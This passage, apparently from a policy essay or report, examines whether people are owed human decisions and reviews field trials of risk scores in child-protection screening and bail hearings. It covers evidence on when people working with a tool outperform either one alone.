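Susienka argues that people are owed a human decider in some cases even if an AI would reach the same conclusion. She is concerned with high-stakes decisions made by someone who already has duties to the person affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient. Her argument has four main steps:

1. Respect for someone's dignity requires recognising what a decision means for that person's life.
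2. In high-stakes cases, somebody must therefore "bear the moral weight", which means appreciating what is at stake and taking responsibility for the choice.
3. An AI system can't do this.
4. So handing it the decision fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

She adds that people who hand over decisions also stop using their own moral capacities and give up responsibility for their society. On this view, a right to a human decision protects the people who make decisions as well as those subject to them. She thinks the public should debate where that right applies.

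The argument that dignity gives defendants a right to a human judge doesn't depend on tools making mistakes, so more accurate tools would not answer it. It would require a human judge even when a tool would wrongly jail fewer people. Suppose human judges wrongly jail 120 of every 1,000 defendants and a tool would wrongly jail 100. The right to a human judge would then mean 20 more people wrongly jailed, and it is hard to see how that serves their dignity. The right might still be justified if defendants valued it enough, but finding out would require asking them.

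Human decisions don't always show the respect Susienka has in mind, either. A Black defendant jailed because of the unequal treatment that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found in New York was judged by a human but hardly recognised as an individual. Susienka could reply, perhaps correctly, that the judge failed in a duty that a machine could not have, but that gives the defendant little reason to prefer the judge.

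A right to human review may be easier to defend if the person affected can choose whether to use it. A benefits applicant could accept an automated approval within minutes, or ask an official to review a refusal. Students in England had a similar option through an appeals process meant to deal with unreliable grades. But they needed their grades immediately to take up university places, so a review weeks later might have come too late.

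### When people accept automated decisions

Exam regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also used statistical models in 2020, and all had to abandon the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* looks for common causes in the four cases. The regulators did not publish the full method in advance or explain how uncertain the results were. Like Boston's officials with their timetable, they consulted people mostly about the process and much less about its effects on individuals. Few people checked individual results before release, although grades far below the teacher's estimate were bound to attract attention.

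Many people also believed that the models had disadvantaged poorer students. The regulators' analyses showed that the gaps between groups had not widened, but this did little to reassure people. The models relied on each school's past results, so students at schools with weak records could see that their own work had not decided their grade, and evidence about group averages does not address that complaint.

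Yet people accept statistics in exams every year. Examiners use them to set grade boundaries, and a student who misses an A by one mark rarely blames an algorithm. The Office for Statistics Regulation puts this down to familiarity. Another likely reason is that the student sat the exam and so could affect the result.

How fair people think an algorithm is also depends on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people read descriptions of decisions made by managers or algorithms. They thought algorithms were as fair as managers at assigning work and setting shifts, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

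Whether people think they are dealing with a human or a machine may also affect them more than how it behaves. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and researchers sometimes lied to them about which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot. Similarly, if families are less willing to work with an agency that uses software to make decisions, a more accurate tool could lead to worse results, and the agency could not honestly avoid this by hiding the software.

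Acceptance is a poor test of whether a decision is good. The rule that ended England's protests gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's, so no one's grade could go down. Its popularity does not show that students trusted teachers more than a formula. Nobody asked students from earlier years, whose grades were worth less in comparison.

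## What field trials show when people decide with a tool

Most institutions that adopt a tool leave a person in charge. To learn whether this works, researchers have to compare three arrangements: a person deciding alone, a person deciding with the tool, and the tool deciding alone. Complementarity is the case in which a person with the tool does better than either would alone. If $L$ is the average loss from mistakes under an arrangement, complementarity requires

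$$L_{\text{person with tool}}<\min(L_{\text{person}},\,L_{\text{tool}})$$

An agency that has ruled out automation needs to know whether the tool improves its staff's decisions. It should also know whether the tool alone would do better still, and by how much, because keeping a person in charge would then mean worse decisions.

### How a combination can fall between its parts

Suppose a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a caseworker is wrong in 250, and both are wrong in 100 of the same cases. They disagree on 250 cases, of which the tool is right in 150 and the caseworker in 100. If she settles each disagreement with a coin toss, the pair will make about 225 mistakes, which is better than the caseworker alone but worse than the tool alone. To beat the tool, she has to settle more than 150 of the 250 disagreements correctly. If she settled all of them correctly, the pair would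 make only 100 mistakes.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a laboratory study by Green and Chen, people's predictions about defendants were more accurate with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe a tool deciding alone. Colorado law requires child-protection agencies to investigate some allegations regardless of the family's score from the tool, and agencies cannot investigate anyone based on a score alone. Researchers therefore randomise whether staff see the tool, and estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided. This is hard to estimate because the records show only what followed from the decision a person made.

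### Child-protection teams in Colorado

Grimon and Mills randomised access to the Colorado score, which predicts removal from home. The February 2026 version of their study covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals, over 17 months from November 2020. When a household first came up, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden, and that assignment held for any later reports. After the team had heard the caller's account, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen listed every child but displayed the household's highest score most prominently. The investigators who later visited families had no access to the tool.

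The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency did not control. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the first referral. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Visits per child | Score hidden | Change with score shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
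| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The 21 per cent fall in injuries is the best-known result. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent, and an earlier version of the study put the fall at 29 per cent. A combined index of all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell by about 60 per cent, but they had not registered this measure in advance either.

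The score probably helped. All six measures moved in the same direction. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 per cent of the children assigned to have their scores shown. These children did about as well as those whose scores were hidden, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the trial was too small to show whether the score changed how many children the authorities later removed from home.

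A spillover between families could also have exaggerated the benefit. The teams investigated about 30 per cent of referrals whether or not they saw the score, so a visit to one family could mean no visit to another. If families with hidden scores had lost out, their children should have done worse on days when the teams saw more scores. The researchers found no sign of this, although their estimates were imprecise.

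### How the teams used the score

The teams did not send more investigators to high-scoring families, which would have been the simplest explanation. They investigated almost the same share of families at every level of risk, and the score barely changed that share. An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high scorers, but that difference disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool.

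Teams can have good reasons not to follow the score. The caller's allegation often matters more than the family's history, and the agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the top-scoring children in the previous year. Another visit might have done little for those children, so the teams may have considered the likely effect of a visit as well as the risk.

The teams did choose different families, though. The software assigned households at random, so the two groups of children faced the same dangers at the start. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose scores the team had seen suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm afterwards. The agency investigated none of these children, so the scores had probably helped teams recognise which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the score was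 available, compared with 6 per cent when it was not.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation. As evidence, they found that teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

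This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the score helped. The researchers chose the word lists themselves, and the changes in wording were small. They also can't rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have reminded the teams to think about the family's history.

The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. When teams couldn't see it, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than a non-Black child in the same range. The rates were similar when teams could see the score. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true change could be much smaller.

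### What the score might have done alone

To estimate the results of automation, Grimon and Mills used a hypothetical rule under which the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They applied it to the children whose scores had been hidden and compared who would have been investigated with the teams' decisions.

| Team's decision | Rule's decision | Harm if the rule had decided |
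|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Same as recorded |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | Same as recorded |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | Assumed to be no worse than recorded |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Assumed to fall by a fixed amount |

For a child in the last row with recorded harm $y_i$, the estimated harm is

$$\max(y_i-R,\;H_{\min})$$

where $R$ is the benefit of an investigation and $H_{\min}$ is the index value for a child with no hospital visits of the relevant kinds. Nobody knows $R$, so the researchers tried a range of values.

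The third row favours the rule by assuming that children lose nothing when the rule cancels their visit. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule as long as an investigation lowered harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is generous, since the gap in harm between children who went into foster care and the rest was only about half a standard deviation. The difference between the teams and the rule could be due to chance. But because the estimate for the rule is a best case, even a near tie suggests that the rule would have done worse.

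Random assignment supports the claim that the score helped the teams. The evidence for complementarity is less direct because it also depends on assumptions about investigations that never took place. The comparison is weak too, because the hypothetical rule ignores the caller's allegation. A tool that could take the allegation into account might do better.

The researchers also asked whether the agency should have required an investigation for every child with a score of 20. Among top-scoring children whom the teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when the score was hidden, but only about 0.1 above it when the team had seen the score. Such a rule might therefore have helped considerably where the score was hidden, but it would have added little where teams could see it. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children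 than the teams did, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for them.

### The same kind of score in other counties

Baron and colleagues ran a similar trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score along with the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

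The score seems to have worked differently in the two trials. In Northampton, it seems to have served as a warning flag, since the additional help went to the children with the highest scores. Baron told StateScoop, in *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, that it nudged staff to pay particular attention to a family "but not in any prescriptive way". In Colorado, it seems to have served more as a summary that left the teams free to look at other things. The difference may be due to the stage at which staff used the score. The Colorado teams were deciding whether to send an investigator, often to a family that had recently had one, while a supervisor in Northampton who looks more closely at a case can offer help that an earlier visit did not.

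Repeat reports are a less reliable measure of safety than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour might report, so more placements could reduce reports even if some of those children had been safe at home. Allegheny County's tool was once designed to predict repeat reports. Its designers later dropped that outcome because a high score did not always point to serious abuse or neglect, according to the county's review *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). In Colorado, the number of repeat reports did not clearly change, although hospital visits fell.

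The Northampton score also affects the outcome it predicts, which is removal from home. Showing the score to supervisors led to more removals among high-scoring children. A later check could therefore overstate the score's accuracy, whether or not those children needed to leave home.

Another western American county used a score of this kind only in morning meetings, because its case-management system could not display it in the afternoon. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the morning and afternoon meetings using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and chose the less intrusive kind of investigation more often. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change. The effects were small and faded over time, so a trial that covers only the first year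 or two may overstate a tool's lasting influence.

Allegheny County goes further by making an investigation the default for the highest scores. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) compares decisions before and after the county introduced its tool in 2016. The gap between Black and white children narrowed by 31 per cent in investigation rates and by about 48 per cent in removals. Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, many of which fall under the default. Missed cases and needless investigations became less common for both groups.

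This was not a randomised trial, and two of the three authors had built the tool. They also judged mistakes by later removals, the outcome that the tool predicts. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' earlier *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reports that the tool and the policies around it may have slightly lowered one measure of accuracy.

### A bail judge in Wisconsin

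The best evidence against complementarity comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there can release someone on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the facts about age and criminal record behind them. In all cases, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or record.

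The score had very little effect in the first 1,891 cases. The judge granted signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people without a printout and 705 of the 948 with one. The score may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial to compare all three arrangements. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and 76 per cent after seeing it. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so the second figure alone is a poor measure of how far the judge followed the tool. The printout did not significantly change how often the judge demanded bail from people who would have behaved well, or released people who went on to miss court or commit a crime.

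The researchers then worked out limits on how the recommendation would have done alone. Among the 943 cases without a printout, it differed from the judge's decision in 284. In 195 of these, the judge granted a signature bond where the recommendation was cash bail, so the records show how the person behaved after a signature bond. In the other 89, the judge demanded bail and the recommendation was a signature bond, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved. Let $m$ be the number of the 195 who misbehaved, and $u$ the unknown number of the 89 who would have done so. The recommendation's mistakes minus the judge's are then

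$$(195-2m)+(2u-89)$$

Since $u$ must lie between 0 and 89, the difference lies between $106-2m$ and $284-2m$. If 15 of the 195 committed a violent crime ($m=15$), the recommendation would have made at least 76 more mistakes than the judge, whatever the value of $u$. If 60 of them missed court ($m=60$), the recommendation could have made anywhere from 14 fewer mistakes to 164 more. The researchers narrowed these limits by using the other half of the trial and the facts of each case.

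The researchers found that following the recommendation alone would have led to needless bail far more often than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, it would also have led to clearly more mistakes overall. The researchers also gave the language model Llama 3 the facts behind the score and asked it for a decision. Its decisions were also much harsher than the judge's and included more mistakes.

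These comparisons depend on how much each kind of mistake counts. Only about 6 per cent of the people in the trial went on to commit a violent crime, so a judge who never demanded bail would be wrong about violence in about 6 per cent of cases. Counting all mistakes equally therefore favours leniency. When the researchers varied the weights, the judge was clearly better than the score on violent crime if a needless demand for bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a missed crime. Someone who thinks a missed violent crime is more than three times as bad as a needless demand for bail can't tell from these data which is better. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The score was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

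The trial is also limited because it tested one judge in one county, and the data cover about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. The judge decided cases both with and without the printouts, so anything learned from them could have affected the decisions made without them. Some of the recommendation's harshness reflects the county's tolerance for risk rather than bad forecasts. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it did not see the police account. The New York algorithm, which outperformed judges in simulations, was a much richer model than the Public Safety Assessment, so the two results are compatible.

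### When people override a tool

Judges often overrule risk scores, and both critics and defenders of human discretion cite this. An override might reflect a relevant fact that the tool didn't account for, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, or it might bring back the mistakes the tool was meant to prevent.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to distinguish these possibilities by studying 62 bail judges, a minority of whom did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers collected facts the algorithm did not use from case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and homelessness. They then trained a model to predict each judge's decisions. Adding these facts improved the model's predictions for the successful judges but worsened them for the others. This suggests that the successful judges used the facts consistently, while the others reacted to them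 erratically or reacted to something else. The sample is small, and the study doesn't show whether a court could have identified the successful judges in advance or trained the rest to imitate them.

People can also override a tool in ways that few would defend. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice in ways linked to the defendant's age, marital status, job and race. These departures tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences. The advice also lost influence over time, which counts against the fear that judges grow to rely on a tool without thinking.

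Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County seem to have done better. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, but the screeners did not simply follow the faulty scores of its first year. They could look up the records the tool used, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family.

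### Conditions for complementarity

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. One explanation, which Grimon and Mills take from the study, is that people who have more expertise than a tool and know where their advantage lies are better at judging when to rely on it.

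The Wisconsin trial doesn't fit the average pattern, because the judge seems to have been better than the score and still gained nothing from it. Comparing that trial with Colorado's helps show which of the proposed conditions might matter.

| Proposed condition | Colorado teams | Wisconsin judge | Evidence for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the tool lacks | The caller's allegation | Police account, lawyers' information | Indirect, from comparing judges and experiments |
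| Clear inputs | Training on what the score covers | Printout of the facts used | No trial varied it |
| Time pressure | Minutes to review a long family history | A short record to read | Larger gains in complicated cases |
| Group discussion | About five people | One person | Unclear differences by team size |

Private information is the best-supported explanation of how people improve on a tool. A person who knows nothing beyond the tool's inputs can do better only by weighing those inputs better, which experts rarely manage. But the Wisconsin judge also had private information, so having it can't be enough. The designers in Colorado kept the score narrow, partly to remind the teams that their own work still mattered. This may have helped, but the trial did not test a version of the score that used the allegation, so nobody knows whether a fuller tool would have led to better or worse decisions.

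Clear inputs may help people use a tool well, but neither the Colorado nor the Wisconsin trial tested this, because neither explained the inputs to some staff and not to others. Every Colorado team knew that the score summarised past records, and supervisors still described it correctly at the end of the trial. The Wisconsin judge could see the relevant facts on the printout, apparently without benefit.

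The time-pressure explanation has more support, though the evidence is indirect. About 71 per cent of the Colorado children had family records with the agency, and a team had only minutes to make sense of them. A score that summarises those records saves a team much more work than a score based on a few facts about age and criminal record saves a judge. The larger gains in complicated cases are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not randomise how complicated a case was or how long a team had. Complicated cases also involved more harm that a better decision could prevent.

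The evidence on group discussion is the weakest. Colleagues may notice when a team member has misunderstood a score, and laboratory studies have found that groups often use AI advice more accurately and fairly than individuals do. In Colorado, racial and other disparities seemed to fall more when teams were larger, but the researchers could not detect a difference in overall benefit between large and small teams. Team size also depended on who was available each day, not on random assignment. No team member decided alone with the score, so the trial can't show whether a single caseworker would have benefited as much. An agency could test this by randomly assigning referrals to either one worker or a team, and showing the score for half the referrals in each group.
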